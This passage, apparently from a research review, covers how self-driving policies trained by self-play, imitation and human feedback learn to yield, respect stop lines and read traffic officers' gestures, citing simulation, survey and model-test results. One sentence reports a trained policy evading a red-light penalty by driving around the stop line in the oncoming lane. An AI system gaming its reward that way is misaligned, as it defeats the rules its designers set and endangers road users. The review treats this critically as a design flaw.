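In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) of the University of Tartu in Estonia ran much more specific tests. They eventually want to put a self-play policy on a real car in Tartu. They trained the policy on a detailed map with 436 km of lanes. Each training episode used a 200-metre square with 32 vehicles, up to 48 additional stationary vehicles at the roadside, and pedestrians who crossed along fixed paths.

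The reward closely followed Gigaflow's, with penalties for collisions, harsh acceleration and running red lights, and rewards for reaching waypoints and staying aligned with the lane. It had no term for giving way to pedestrians and no penalty for crossing a stop line where there were no lights. The map did not distinguish stop signs from yield signs, and the researchers treated all of these lines as yield lines, where a driver needs to stop only to let someone else go.

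Each car observed the 63 nearest objects and 200 nearest pieces of road within 100 metres, with no sensor errors and no objects hidden from view. The input did not label objects as pedestrians or vehicles, although their size and speed could reveal which they were. The policy the researchers tested most closely was about a tenth the size of Apple's and had trained on 57 years of simulated driving.

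The lane-choice test used 128 scenarios in which a car had to turn but started in the wrong lane. The policy turned from the wrong lane only once, so it had clearly learned which lane to use. Before right turns it usually moved over almost immediately, but before left turns it waited until one to three seconds before turning. On a busy street, a lane change that late could mean cutting in front of queuing drivers, which the count of correct turns would not measure.

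The stop-line tests exposed a more serious gap. In 63 scenarios, one car approached a junction or roundabout on the main road and another approached on a side road with a stop line, timed so that they would collide if neither changed speed. No collisions occurred, so one car gave way every time, but in 37 of the 63 scenarios (59%) it was the car on the main road, which had priority.

The researchers then hid the stop lines from the policy and reran the scenarios. This changed who gave way in only one of the 63, where the side-road car began to yield after its stop line was hidden. The test therefore provided no evidence that the policy used the stop lines.

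Stop lines had no effect here, which is odd because signals acquired a meaning in the 2020 experiments without any reward for obeying them. A plausible reason is that the Tartu cars had perfect perception, since Pal and colleagues found that cars relied on signals more when their sensors were noisy. Sisask and colleagues want to add hidden objects and detection errors to their simulator to prepare for real sensors. Repeating the stop-line experiment with those changes would test this explanation.

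### When avoiding a collision looks like yielding

The crosswalk tests used 64 scenarios, each in two versions. In one version, a pedestrian stood at the roadside waiting to cross, and the policy stopped for them in 39% of cases. In the other, the pedestrian walked across on a fixed path:

| What the car did when the pedestrian was crossing | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Stopped before the crosswalk | 14% |
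| Drove across in front of the pedestrian | 15% |
| Drove across behind the pedestrian | 71% |

Sisask and colleagues count the first and last rows as yielding, which gives a rate of 85%. If yielding means stopping to let the pedestrian cross, the rate is 14%.

Passing behind a pedestrian can be considerate. Human drivers do it too, and few pedestrians mind if they are already well clear. But a car can also pass behind a pedestrian without slowing down for them. Suppose a pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second steps into a lane 3.5 metres wide, which takes them 2.5 seconds to cross. A car 30 metres away and travelling at a constant 10 metres per second arrives after 3 seconds, half a second after the pedestrian has cleared the lane. The car hasn't slowed, but an observer who records only the order in which they crossed would say that it yielded.

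A car avoids a collision if it and the pedestrian are never in the same place at the same time, but to yield it must also let the pedestrian cross without hurrying, stopping or worrying about the car. In the example, a pedestrian who hesitates for one second will still be in the lane when the car arrives, unless the car brakes.

*A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (Wang, Ebel and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which real pedestrians abandon a crossing and return to the kerb, or step back when they sense danger. Someone who steps back from a car that is about to pass behind them moves into its path. The Tartu pedestrians followed fixed paths and could not react this way, so the tests could not show whether passing behind them would have disturbed a real person.

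The 39% rate for waiting pedestrians is probably the better measure of giving way, since a person standing at the roadside isn't yet in the car's path. But the policy may have stopped in case the person stepped out, as pedestrians did throughout its training. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing the car's behaviour towards people facing the road and people facing away, but the Tartu policy's input describes objects too coarsely for this to be a fair test.

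The stop-line results have a similar problem. The policy drove both cars, so whenever the side-road car went first, the car with priority was running the same network and made room, which a human driver might not do. When Sisask and colleagues ran the policy in CARLA, a simulator where other traffic follows scripted behaviour, it sometimes pulled out to pass a vehicle while another was coming towards it. Both cars braked, and neither then did anything to clear the way. The researchers list too much reliance on other vehicles' cooperation as one of the policy's faults.

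They also watched recordings of 117 stop-sign violations in CARLA. In 62% of them, the car had nobody to give way to. In another 24%, it stopped for a vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it did not stop and created a dangerous situation. The policy had therefore learned to respond to other cars, often sensibly, but not to the sign.

A penalty for failing to yield might help, but it is hard to define, and the researchers have not found a general algorithm for deciding whether a vehicle has yielded at a stop line. A policy can also exploit a badly defined penalty. The researchers' policy sometimes avoided the penalty for crossing on red by driving around the stop line in the oncoming lane. A penalty for driving close to a pedestrian could fail similarly, for example by teaching the car to hurry across before the pedestrian gets near.

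### Adding thirty minutes of human driving

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, combined self-play with imitation. They first trained a small policy, which they call an anchor, to imitate 30 minutes of recorded driving. They then trained a new policy by self-play, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a loss of 1 for a collision or leaving the road, and added a penalty for departing from the anchor:

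training loss = self-play loss + weight × divergence from the anchor

The divergence is large when the new policy assigns a low probability to actions that are likely under the anchor. The policy can still depart from the anchor if the reward for doing so is high enough, for instance where copying the anchor would cause a crash.

The researchers compared this policy with pure self-play and with SMART, an imitation model that predicts road users' next movements. SMART had received extra closed-loop training to keep it close to the recorded driving as its small errors accumulated. In the main test, the policy controlled one car while all other road users repeated their recorded movements. In a second test, copies of the policy controlled all road users.

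| Training method | Human driving data | At-fault collisions with replayed traffic | Collisions among copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 9.5% |
| Imitation | 52 days | 1.6% | 6.1% |
| Pure self-play | None | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 0.2% |

A policy trained to imitate 52 days of driving data did better than one trained only by self-play when the other road users were replayed from recordings of people. It also scored highest on a benchmark that compares the statistics of simulated and recorded driving. But when copies of it drove together, they often collided. A policy can move much as people do and still be poor at working out who goes first when the other car is also responding to it.

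These figures measure collisions, so they are only indirect evidence about yielding. For yielding, Cornelisse and colleagues rely on videos, in which the anchored policy leaves larger gaps, cuts in less and gives way more at junctions than the pure self-play policy does. The anchored policy also took an average of 64 time steps to finish a scenario, compared with 38 for pure self-play. The researchers attribute this difference to reinforcement learning discounting later rewards, which makes it worth arriving as early as possible. Some of the anchored policy's apparent politeness may therefore just be a more normal speed. Counting which car went first when either could have would help to settle this.

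The anchor learned only from the cars that had recorded the data, whose paths the researchers considered the best in quality, so the policy may drive more courteously than the surrounding traffic. On the 200 most difficult interactive scenarios, where cars had to coordinate closely, the policy's at-fault collision rate rose from 0.7% to between 2.1% and 2.8%, partly because some replayed cars cut in too abruptly for it to avoid them.

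### Why imitation copies rudeness too

Imitation learning scores a policy on how closely it matches recorded drivers, whether or not they were courteous. Suppose that at one merge, six out of ten recorded drivers let a car in and four close the gap. If the policy outputs a single path and training minimises squared error, the path with the lowest error is an average of the two, so the car slows slightly and the merging driver can't tell whether to go.

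A policy that outputs probabilities avoids this compromise, but it learns to close the gap 40% of the time. If engineers make it always choose the most likely action, it will always yield at this merge and never yield at one where the proportions are reversed. Either way, it has learned how often local drivers yield, but not that a driver in the through lane is expected to let one car in.

The recordings also tend to omit why a driver made room, which may have been because someone waved or caught their eye. If the data contain only positions and speeds, the polite and impolite cases can look identical until one driver slows down, so the policy can do no better than match the average behavior.

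That average depends on where the recordings come from. In the roundabout study described earlier, courtesy explained drivers' behaviour far more often at one American site than at a German one. A policy trained to imitate drivers at one site would follow the same habits at the other. More data from the same streets would give a more accurate estimate of local habits, both good and bad.

Engineers can limit what a policy copies. In Wang, Fernandez and Stiller's *Learning Safe and Human-like High-level Decisions for Unsignalized Intersections*, a policy learns from human drivers how to weigh risk, progress, comfort and politeness, but a separate safety rule lets the car cross only if it would leave the junction a minimum time before a vehicle with priority reaches it. The researchers calculated this time gap for 4,057 recorded crossings, assuming that both vehicles accelerated as hard as they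 could. The gap was more than half a second in 81.4% and more than a second in 61.6%.

They set the minimum at half a second because most drivers seemed to think this was enough to keep others from feeling endangered. Nearly a fifth of the recorded crossings were at or below that minimum, and a minimum of one second would have ruled out almost two fifths. The recordings cover the whole range of human behaviour, so someone has to decide which part of it is acceptable.

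### Too few officers to learn from

Police officers directing traffic are harder to learn about by imitation than rude drivers, because so few of them appear in the recordings. Wu and colleagues write that routine driving dominates real-world data, and that even dense motorway merges and left turns across oncoming traffic are rare. They add that the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large public dataset used by many of these researchers, has very few cyclists. Officers directing traffic probably appear even less often than cyclists or these manoeuvres.

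As a rough illustration, if an officer controls one in every 10,000 junction crossings, a million recorded crossings would include 100 with an officer. In many of these, the recorded car would be following the one in front, so perhaps 20 would show a driver responding directly to a gesture, and fewer would show a gesture that contradicts a traffic light. Because these crossings are so rare, a policy that ignored officers entirely would lose almost nothing in its average training score. Engineers can give such scenes more weight, but only after finding them in the data.

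The data format makes this worse, because most of the simulators described here represent road users as boxes with a position, size, direction and speed. An officer appears as a pedestrian-sized box, without the uniform or arm movements. If the officer waves a driver through a red light, the recording shows someone running the light while a pedestrian stands in the road, and a policy that imitated it would learn the wrong lesson. Scenarios in the Waymo dataset also last only nine seconds, which is often too short to include both an officer's order to stop and the signal to go. The 30 minutes of data used for the anchored policy amount to about 200 such clips, which could easily include no officers.

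Systems that learn from camera images can at least see the gestures, but they still need enough examples to learn what the gestures mean.

More self-play cannot make up for this if the simulator has no officers. The rule-based road users that Wu and colleagues describe in their introduction include crashed vehicles, construction zones and jaywalking pedestrians, but nobody directing traffic. Apple's training method concentrates on the more informative simulated moments by discarding the roughly 80% in which the choice of action made little difference. This helps with unusual situations only if they arise in the simulator.

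Engineers could add an officer to the simulation whose signals the cars can observe. The 2020 results suggest that at a crowded junction with poor visibility, cars might learn to follow these signals without any reward for obedience, because doing so would prevent collisions. But a lone car in that experiment had no need to follow a traffic signal, so a car trained the same way would probably ignore an officer at an empty junction, as would a planner with only a courtesy term.

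A large enough penalty for disobeying would correct this, but the policy would reliably obey only the kinds of officer and gesture that engineers had included in the simulator.

### What simulated road users cannot show

The other road users in these tests are also models of people, or recordings that cannot respond. Some replayed cars drive into the test car from behind, so Cornelisse and colleagues count at-fault collisions separately. Policies they trained only against replayed traffic had at-fault collision rates of 0.2–0.3% in that traffic but 0.8–1.2% among copies of themselves, because they had adapted to road users who never react.

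Rule-based traffic reacts to other vehicles, but only in limited ways. A common model, the Intelligent Driver Model, adjusts a car's speed to keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. When Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested their policy among such cars on scenarios from the Waymo dataset, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. They attribute 55.6% of these to the rule-based cars, some of which swerved directly into the policy's car. Such traffic can test whether a policy reacts safely, but not whether it merges as other drivers expect, because the model doesn't represent those expectations.

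Better pedestrian models narrow the gap. The simulated pedestrian built by Wang, Ebel and colleagues sees only some of the nearby vehicles, misjudges their distance and takes a fraction of a second to change pace. It is trained by reinforcement learning to balance safety against waiting and effort. It reproduces a range of behaviours found in studies of real pedestrians, such as accepting smaller gaps in traffic after a long wait, and its developers can adjust it to local traffic norms. A driving policy trained with this pedestrian would have to cope with hesitation and retreat, which the Tartu policy never encountered.

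Researchers can check simulated drivers only against behaviour that has already been measured. If nobody has studied how drivers in a queue respond when a robotaxi lets in three cars instead of one, the simulated drivers' responses will depend on their training or their programmers' assumptions. They may brake, wait or change lanes, but they don't judge whether the robotaxi was considerate, and real drivers' judgements are part of what makes letting one car in a norm.

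## Experiments and surveys with people: which behaviour counts as courteous

Simulated drivers have no feelings about being cut off, so researchers who want to know what counts as considerate have to ask people or watch how they react. They have put drivers in virtual reality, paid people to play an online game against a self-driving car, interviewed experts and surveyed the public. None of these studies tested a policy that drives on public roads, so they can help a developer decide which behaviour to train for but can't show that a commercial robotaxi has learned it.

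### Three cars at a junction in virtual reality

Yang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles*, had 50 New York City drivers meet an automated car at simulated junctions. Each participant wore a headset and used a steering wheel and pedals. The junctions had no lights and a yield sign on both approaches. The automated car matched its speed to the participant's so that the two arrived together and had to work out who would go first. It then behaved in one of three ways:

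- The responsive car used a neural network, trained on recordings of pairs of human drivers, to decide whether to go. If the answer was no, it kept slowing down and consulted the network again.
- The always-yield car slowed down, crept towards the junction at a low constant speed, and drove through once it got there.
- The never-yield car drove straight through.

The only learned part was the responsive car's decision to go. A hand-written program took all three cars through the stages of the encounter, and their speed came from the Intelligent Driver Model, the car-following formula used for rule-based traffic. The responsive car was therefore far simpler than an end-to-end policy.

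Every participant met each version of the car at four junction layouts. After each encounter, they used five-point scales to rate how hesitant, relaxed and stressed they had felt. Participants noticed the other car in 544 of the 600 encounters, and the researchers analysed only those.

| Rating | Always-yield car, compared with responsive car | Never-yield car, compared with responsive car | Partial eta squared |
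|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitance | 0.39 higher | No significant difference | 0.025 |
| Relaxation | 0.55 lower | 0.90 lower | 0.180 |
| Stress | 0.49 higher | 0.78 higher | 0.151 |

Partial eta squared is the share of the variation in ratings that the car's behaviour explains, after excluding variation explained by other factors. By this measure, the car's behaviour had a substantial effect on how people felt and a small effect on how much they hesitated. A difference of half a point is half the distance between "neutral" and "relaxed".

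### Why always yielding was not courteous

People hesitated most with the car that always gave way. Some couldn't tell whether it would stop or roll on through the junction. One called it "pushy aggressive", because drivers who inch forward are usually pressing others to hurry. The car that never gave way was the most stressful of the three, but some participants found it easy to deal with because they could see at once that they would have to wait.

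These results count against giving way ambiguously, but not necessarily against always giving way. A car that always yielded by stopping well short of the junction and staying there might leave people in less doubt, but the researchers didn't test one. It could still cause a deadlock if the other driver also waited. One participant recalled stopping opposite Waymo cars in San Francisco for up to 30 seconds while neither vehicle moved. That is only one person's recollection, but two very considerate players got stuck in the same way in the crossing game described earlier.

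To be courteous, then, a car has to yield in a way that the other driver can recognise in time to use the gap. Some of the simulation studies recorded only who went first, and a test like that would give the creeping car a perfect score.

The responsive car did best, but unlike the others, it both reacted to the other driver and had learned from human examples when to go. Yang and colleagues did not include a car that reacted in an unfamiliar way, so it is unclear whether the human data mattered. A hand-written rule such as "go if the other car is slowing down" might have done as well.

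The setting also limits the results. Participants were 27 on average, faced no danger and rated brief encounters. Their answers are good evidence of how a single encounter feels, but not of how drivers would treat such a car after meeting it every day for a month.

### What drivers expect and what they approve of

Participants rated the responsive car most familiar, at 8.3 out of 10, against 7.4 for the never-yield car and 7.3 for the always-yield car. However, when the researchers asked people who reacted strongly against the never-yield car whether they recognised such driving, all but two said they did, from New York traffic. One participant rated that car 10 for familiarity but said the encounter was very stressful.

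*Being good (at driving)* (Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues, 2025) uses a distinction from social philosophy between empirical and normative expectations. An empirical expectation is a belief about what other people will do, and a normative expectation is a belief about what they ought to do. For example, people expect some drivers to speed but think they shouldn't. The never-yield car met New Yorkers' empirical expectations but violated their normative ones. Imitation learning alone can reliably satisfy only empirical expectations.

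The paper proposes a standard of good driving called Drivership, based on normative expectations that society broadly shares and that a vehicle can feasibly meet. Discourteous driving may meet the standard if it is safe, but unsafe driving does not, however courteous it is. A car that brakes sharply on a fast road to let someone merge would therefore fail. The paper adds a third category, furtherance expectations, for behaviour that people do not now ask for but that could improve traffic. For instance, people think both drivers should pull onto the shoulder after a minor motorway collision, but leaving at the next exit may be safer.

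Four of the seven authors work at Waymo, and the others are at universities. The paper is therefore a good guide to how people at a leading developer think about courtesy. It reports no new survey or experiment, and it is not independent evidence of what the public wants. A standard that allows safe but discourteous driving would also suit any developer whose cars drive more safely than courteously.

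Fraade-Blanar and colleagues suggest surprise as one measure, comparing what a car does with what other road users would have predicted. This could catch an abrupt lane change. But it is based on what people expect drivers to do, so where people are used to being cut off, a car that cuts them off may score well.

### Punishing drivers who push in

If people learn that a car will always back down, some will take advantage of it. *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a car could discourage this by retaliating. Fifty-five people in the United States played an online game in which a human-controlled car and a self-driving car approached a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. The car that started closer had the right of way. Each participant played 20 rounds and earned 13 cents a round, minus one cent for every two seconds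 they took to cross.

For 18 participants, the self-driving car was always cautious. It respected the right of way and reversed off the bridge if the human drove onto it out of turn. For the other 37, the car began the same way. But if the human bullied it in one round, it punished them in the next by driving onto the bridge and blocking it. If the human then behaved, the car went back to cooperating. It also sounded its horn while being bullied and throughout each punishment round.

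The researchers calculated the punishment by solving this problem:

maximise the car's reward, subject to the human's reward ≤ θ

The calculation assumes that the human responds optimally to whatever the car does. The cap θ sets how severe the punishment is. With no cap, the car's best strategy in this game is to bully the human every time, and the harshest punishment is to block the bridge indefinitely. Cooper and colleagues set the cap at two cents, which meant blocking the bridge for 18 seconds and then driving on.

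About 15% of participants never bullied the car. Among those who did, 14 of the 31 who faced the punishing car stopped after one offence and the other 17 bullied it again. None of the 16 who faced the cautious car stopped after one offence, a difference that would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.0016). In the group with the punishing car, 85% of people described the car's driving as fair and 73% described their own as fair. Only 32% of those with the cautious car thought their own driving was fair.

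The experiment did not separate the effect of the horn from that of the delay. Cooper and colleagues noticed that without the horn, people didn't understand why the car was blocking them. However, the researchers took the exit survey to suggest that participants responded mainly to how the car drove. The game probably overstates how often people would engage in bullying on a road, because the payments made it profitable and nobody could get hurt.

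According to the literature review in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026), a field experiment with real vehicles by Soni and colleagues found that people accepted smaller gaps and followed more closely when interacting with an automated vehicle. The researchers attributed this to people exploiting the vehicle's defensive driving.

### Could a robotaxi retaliate?

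Retaliation worked in the game because the same person met the same car 20 times in a row. On a city street, the driver who pushes in is usually gone within seconds, and the next person the car meets has done nothing wrong. A fleet could share number-plate records and punish offenders later, but that would mean tracking private citizens in order to obstruct them. Blocking a road for 18 seconds would also delay everyone behind.

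The car would need to be certain who had the right of way. In the game, this depended only on which car started closer. The virtual-reality study showed that real drivers disagree about it. When asked how they decide whether to yield, 46 of the 50 participants mentioned who arrives first and 36 mentioned which way the other car is turning. Only four mentioned the rule that, when two cars arrive together, the driver on the left gives way to the one on the right. Most participants thought that a car turning left should wait for one going straight, whichever direction it came from. A car that punished people for breaking the written rule would often punish drivers who believed it was their turn.

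The horn would also be hard to use. *Towards Understanding Worldwide Cross-cultural Differences in Implicit Driving Cues* (2024), a review, notes that drivers in the United States and Canada mostly reserve it for emergencies and imminent danger, except in big cities such as New York. Outside those cities, a car that honked all the way across a bridge might alarm people who didn't realise the honking was meant as a complaint.

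Even with only four positions for each car, the calculation covered more than 2.6 million game states, and Cooper and colleagues say it would need to be much more efficient to handle driving in finer detail. They also leave open how punishment would interact with a real car's safety features.

It seems more practical for a car that has priority to take a milder approach, in which it keeps moving steadily and gives way only when it must to avoid a collision. This could make pushing in less rewarding without punishing anyone afterwards. The bridge experiment didn't test how well this would work.

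### Experts on crossing a double yellow line

For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), Suryana, Calvert and colleagues interviewed 18 experts, 12 from universities and six from industry, mostly in the Netherlands, the United States and the United Kingdom. The experts gave 13 kinds of reasons that should influence a car's manoeuvres, including safety, legal compliance, fairness, efficiency, comfort and local custom.

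They also watched a video of an automated car behind a cyclist riding at half its speed. A double yellow line prohibited overtaking, the oncoming lane was empty, and the passenger was due at an important meeting. Several experts said the car should overtake anyway. Only one, a specialist in automated vehicle law, said it should stay behind.

The researchers asked what the car would do, but some experts volunteered what it should do, so the answers can't be counted as votes for one behaviour or another. Several experts predicted that the human driver would take over and pass the cyclist, which is possible in a car with a supervised system like Tesla's but not in a robotaxi.

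The experts agreed most about safety but drew different conclusions from it. Some thought staying behind the cyclist was safer because it avoided a risky manoeuvre. Others thought overtaking was safer because a long delay could provoke other drivers, and because cyclists dislike having a car close behind them. From the interviews, Suryana and colleagues derive principles that always put safety first. Under these principles, a car obeys the law by default but may make limited exceptions when a rule defeats an important purpose and safety is fully maintained.

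That last condition would be hard to build into a planner. According to the video's description, no safe passing zone was visible and the line was there for safety reasons. A car relying on the exception would have to conclude from its own sensors that the road authority's judgement didn't apply, a conclusion human drivers often reach, sometimes wrongly.

### Pedestrians and passengers

What people consider courteous can also depend on whether they are riding in the vehicle or walking near it. Golchoubian, Ghafurian and colleagues (2021), in *What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments?*, surveyed 116 people in the United States and Canada about an autonomous golf cart carrying passengers through a shopping mall or an airport. They randomly assigned participants to imagine themselves as pedestrians or as passengers, then showed them sketches of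 nine situations.

When the cart was stuck behind someone walking, most people who imagined themselves as passengers wanted it to stay there. They thought this was safest and that the cart shouldn't rely on people getting out of its way. But most who imagined themselves as the pedestrian chose to step aside, often because they disliked being followed or feared being hit. A policy of staying behind pedestrians would please passengers and might never cause a collision, but it would make one pedestrian after another move out of the way, which developers would miss if they asked only their customers.

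In other situations, the two groups mostly agreed. They wanted the cart to move with a crowd instead of asking people to make way, and thought slowing down or stopping for a crossing pedestrian was safer than swerving around them. If the cart took priority, they felt safer when it signalled. They preferred a complete stop for a running child. They also applied road rules indoors, where there are none. The most common reason people gave for wanting the cart on the left of a corridor was that faster vehicles belong there.

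In this survey, people looked at a drawing of a slow vehicle indoors and said what they would approve of, so it is weak evidence about cars on roads, where speeds are higher and pedestrians have less room to step aside. The difference between the roles is still worth testing on roads, especially since some of the experts raised the same concern about cyclists.

### How far the answers travel

Participants in these studies came from only a few countries. The New York participants drove in one city's traffic, and the bridge and golf-cart studies recruited only North Americans. The ratings in *Would you trust a vehicle merging into your lane?* (2023), a simulator study of merging in congestion, came mainly from people who had driven in the United Kingdom. The researchers say the findings need checking in other traffic cultures and with real vehicles. According to *Towards Understanding Worldwide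 Cross-cultural Differences in Implicit Driving Cues*, earlier comparisons between countries typically covered fewer than ten countries.

Researchers widely expect courtesy to vary by place. Yang and colleagues think their responsive car would do less well in a different driving culture, and one of the Delft experts said cars should adapt to local customs about who yields. The roundabout recordings from Germany and the United States are consistent with this, but they show how people drove, not how they judged an automated car. A stronger test would have drivers in several countries judge the same responsive policy alongside versions trained on local recordings.

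Adapting to local custom also has limits. Another expert interviewed by Suryana and colleagues said that a car should obey the law at roundabouts even where most drivers ignore it, but that it should keep up with surrounding traffic, even above the speed limit, when driving slower would be more dangerous. These views are consistent if a car may break the law only for safety, and not just because most drivers do.

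### Choosing a training target

Each obvious way to turn these findings into a training target has a weakness. Rewarding a car for how often it gives way would favour the creeping car that confused people in New York. Rewarding it for resembling local drivers would reproduce some of the driving that those same people found stressful.

Approval ratings come closer to what people think drivers ought to do. A developer could show people two recordings of the same encounter, ask which they prefer, and train a reward model to predict their choices. The golf-cart survey is a reason to collect these judgements separately from passengers, pedestrians and other drivers. Averaging them would hide the disagreements, so the developer would still have to decide how much each group's view counts, much as they would have to choose the weight in a courtesy term.

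Ratings should probably be combined with measures of what people do, such as how long the other driver hesitates, because someone watching a recording has time to work out what the car is doing. But hesitation alone would be a poor target, because the car that never yielded scored as well on it as the responsive one.

Where custom and law disagree about priority, a car can use custom to predict what other drivers will do and the law to limit what it does itself. Suppose the car arrives from another driver's right and is turning left, while that driver is going straight. The written rule gives the car priority, but most of the New York participants would have expected it to wait. The car should therefore be ready for the other driver to go. Letting them through delays the car by a few seconds and breaks no law.

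People's approval would be a much worse target for teaching a car to obey the police. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues warn that hard-coding every traffic rule in pursuit of a perfect record may fail to allow for officers' instructions. People's ratings would not fix this, because a driver stuck behind a robotaxi that an officer has stopped may well rate it as inconsiderate, particularly if they can't see the officer.

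## Model tests: reading hand gestures and acting on them

A car has to do several things correctly to obey an officer, and researchers have mostly tested one of them, reading the gesture. They have tested specialised gesture recognisers and general vision-language models on recorded videos and photographs. None of these tests included commercial robotaxi software.

### From pixels to obedience

When an officer steps into a junction and raises an arm, a driving system has to:

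1. find the person in its camera images;
2. judge whether that person has authority over traffic;
3. read the gesture;
4. decide whether the gesture is for this car or for traffic on another road;
5. act on it, even against a traffic light;
6. remember the instruction until the officer changes it or leaves the junction to the lights.

An end-to-end network may not perform these steps separately, but an error in any of them can still make it drive wrongly. If each of the six steps succeeded 95% of the time, independently of the others, the car would get all six right only about 74% of the time (0.95⁶). The actual rate could be higher, because failures tend to coincide, for instance in fog, and a car can observe a gesture several times during the few seconds it lasts. Even so, a high score for reading gestures is weak evidence that a car would obey them.

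### Recognisers trained on police gestures

Gestures are easiest to read when they come from a fixed list. Chinese traffic police use eight gestures: stop, go straight, turn left, wait to turn left, turn right, change lanes, slow down and pull over. TPGR, a dataset of these gestures, has only 21 videos containing 3,354 examples, according to the review *Visual Hand Gesture Recognition with Deep Learning* (2025).

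Huang, Berrio and colleagues (2025) note in *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* that people acted out the TPGR gestures in settings not typical of real traffic control, and that the labels lag behind the movements. Acted gestures are probably clearer than those of an officer who is tired and working in the rain. A recogniser scored against late labels will appear to react faster than it does.

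Li, Gao and Fu (2026), in *RSC-GestureNet*, trained a recogniser on CTPGesture, a dataset that covers the same eight gestures. Pose software first marks 17 points on the officer's body, such as the wrists and elbows, and estimates how reliable each one is. The recogniser gives less weight to unreliable points. It uses only the latest 32 frames, about two seconds of video, because future frames are not available while driving. It gives no answer if its confidence is too low.

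The recogniser labelled 93.3% of the test windows correctly. But the officer was making no gesture in 56.6% of them, so a program that always answered "no gesture" would have been right that often. Li and colleagues therefore rely mainly on F1, which combines precision (the share of the recogniser's "stop" answers that are right) with recall (the share of real stop gestures it finds). They average F1 over all the classes so the most common class doesn't dominate. The recogniser scored 91.7% on this measure, compared with 8.0% for always answering "no gesture".

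Stop, arguably the most important command, had the lowest F1, at 85.7%. The model classified about 8.5% of the windows with a stop gesture as "no gesture". Li and colleagues consider this less serious than mistaking a stop for an order to move, an error they penalised during training. At a green light, however, the two mistakes could have the same result, because a planner that receives "no gesture" may follow the light.

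Most of these errors came near the start or end of a gesture, so a car might correct itself a moment later. In 98.8% of cases, the recogniser gave the right command within about 2.7 seconds of a change. A car travelling at 10 metres per second covers 27 metres in that time. Poor light was a bigger problem, with an average F1 of 81.0% when the researchers darkened frames from three test videos and reran the pose software.

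Tandon and colleagues cite another recogniser that correctly identified traffic controllers' gestures almost 97% of the time, taking about 0.6 seconds. Its developers tested it under controlled conditions with a standard set of gestures, so it is unclear how well it would work in smoke or bad weather, or when an officer is partly hidden from view.

Other datasets leave out even more of the scene. *Traffic Control Gesture Recognition for Autonomous Vehicles* (Wiederer, Bouazizi and colleagues, 2020) provides 250 sequences of actors directing traffic, recorded as moving 3D skeletons. A recogniser trained on them doesn't learn to find the person in the scene or identify a uniform.

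*Gesture Matters* (Mahdi, Rezaei and Merat, 2026) used video of real traffic, but of pedestrians instead of officers. Its method sorted gestures into four categories (stop, go, thanks or greeting, and none) with 87% accuracy. The thanks or greeting category matters because a car that mistakes a friendly wave for permission to go could hit someone.

Together these results suggest that engineers can train a recogniser to read a fixed set of gestures fairly well in good conditions. They give less reason to expect that it will understand officers who improvise. The wave for "go" has no internationally recommended form, so a recogniser trained on one country's list of gestures may encounter a wave that was not in its training data.

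### General models and improvised gestures

Vision-language models learn from a wide range of images and text, so they might understand gestures that no traffic dataset includes. Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer (2025), in *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?*, tested three of these models without first training them on gestures. They chose VideoLLaMA2, VideoLLaMA3 and Qwen2, which can run offline on local hardware.

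The test data were eight videos, each one to four seconds long. A single actor stood against a white wall, one to two metres from the camera, and made gestures such as "stop", "reverse", "follow" and "hail". In two of the videos, the actor stopped the camera car while sending other vehicles through. The researchers cut the videos into eight-frame clips, each about a quarter of a second long, and measured the models' understanding in three ways.

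The researchers first had each model describe the clips, then used software to score how close its wording was to a reference description by a licensed driver who knew what each gesture meant. Identical wording scores 1. Descriptions by other licensed drivers, whom the researchers call experts, averaged 0.54, while the models averaged between 0.44 and 0.50. This measure barely separates people from models, since two accurate descriptions of a gesture can use very different words.

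The second measure was more revealing. Each model had to choose one of nine gesture labels for every clip:

| Who labelled the clips | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Qwen2 answered "stop" for 56 of the 62 clips, and VideoLLaMA2 answered "hail" for 53, so neither distinguished much between gestures. VideoLLaMA3 did better but confused "reverse" with "stop". On the road, a car that made this mistake would stop instead of backing up when an officer was trying to clear space for an ambulance.

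For the third measure, someone read the descriptions aloud to a volunteer, who acted them out. The researchers then compared the volunteer's pose with the original actor's. The reference description produced the smallest error and Qwen2's the largest. But they report this for only one video, and the volunteer was a different height from the actor, so the result adds little evidence.

The test was hard even for the experts, who scored 0.70. A quarter of a second is often too short to show whether a hand is waving or still, and some labels, such as "forward" and "follow", overlap. The experts also had an unfair advantage because they knew the whole video and its title, so the gap between 0.39 and 0.70 may overstate how much better people are at reading such short clips.

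The scored videos show no police officers. Bossen and colleagues used a Tesla's cameras to film officers directing traffic at a bike race and published 18 of these recordings, but they did not label the gestures or test the models on them. *Looking and Listening Inside and Outside* (2026) describes the work as pilot evidence that vision-language models working from video alone are not yet reliable enough for safety-critical decisions.

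Larger tests would need much more footage than existing collections provide. *Understanding Pedestrian Gesture Misrecognition* (2025) found explicit gestures towards the vehicle in only 23 of 346 videos from JAAD, a dataset of real encounters between pedestrians and vehicles.

### Naming a gesture and choosing a response

A model that names a gesture correctly may still choose the wrong response. *SafeGesture* (Kim, Afroogh and Jiao, 2026) scores these two abilities separately. It uses 100 photographs of each of six hand gestures, including an open palm, a pointing finger and a thumbs-up, and combines every photograph with each of eight written descriptions of a setting. This makes 48 pairs of gesture and setting, and 4,800 test items.

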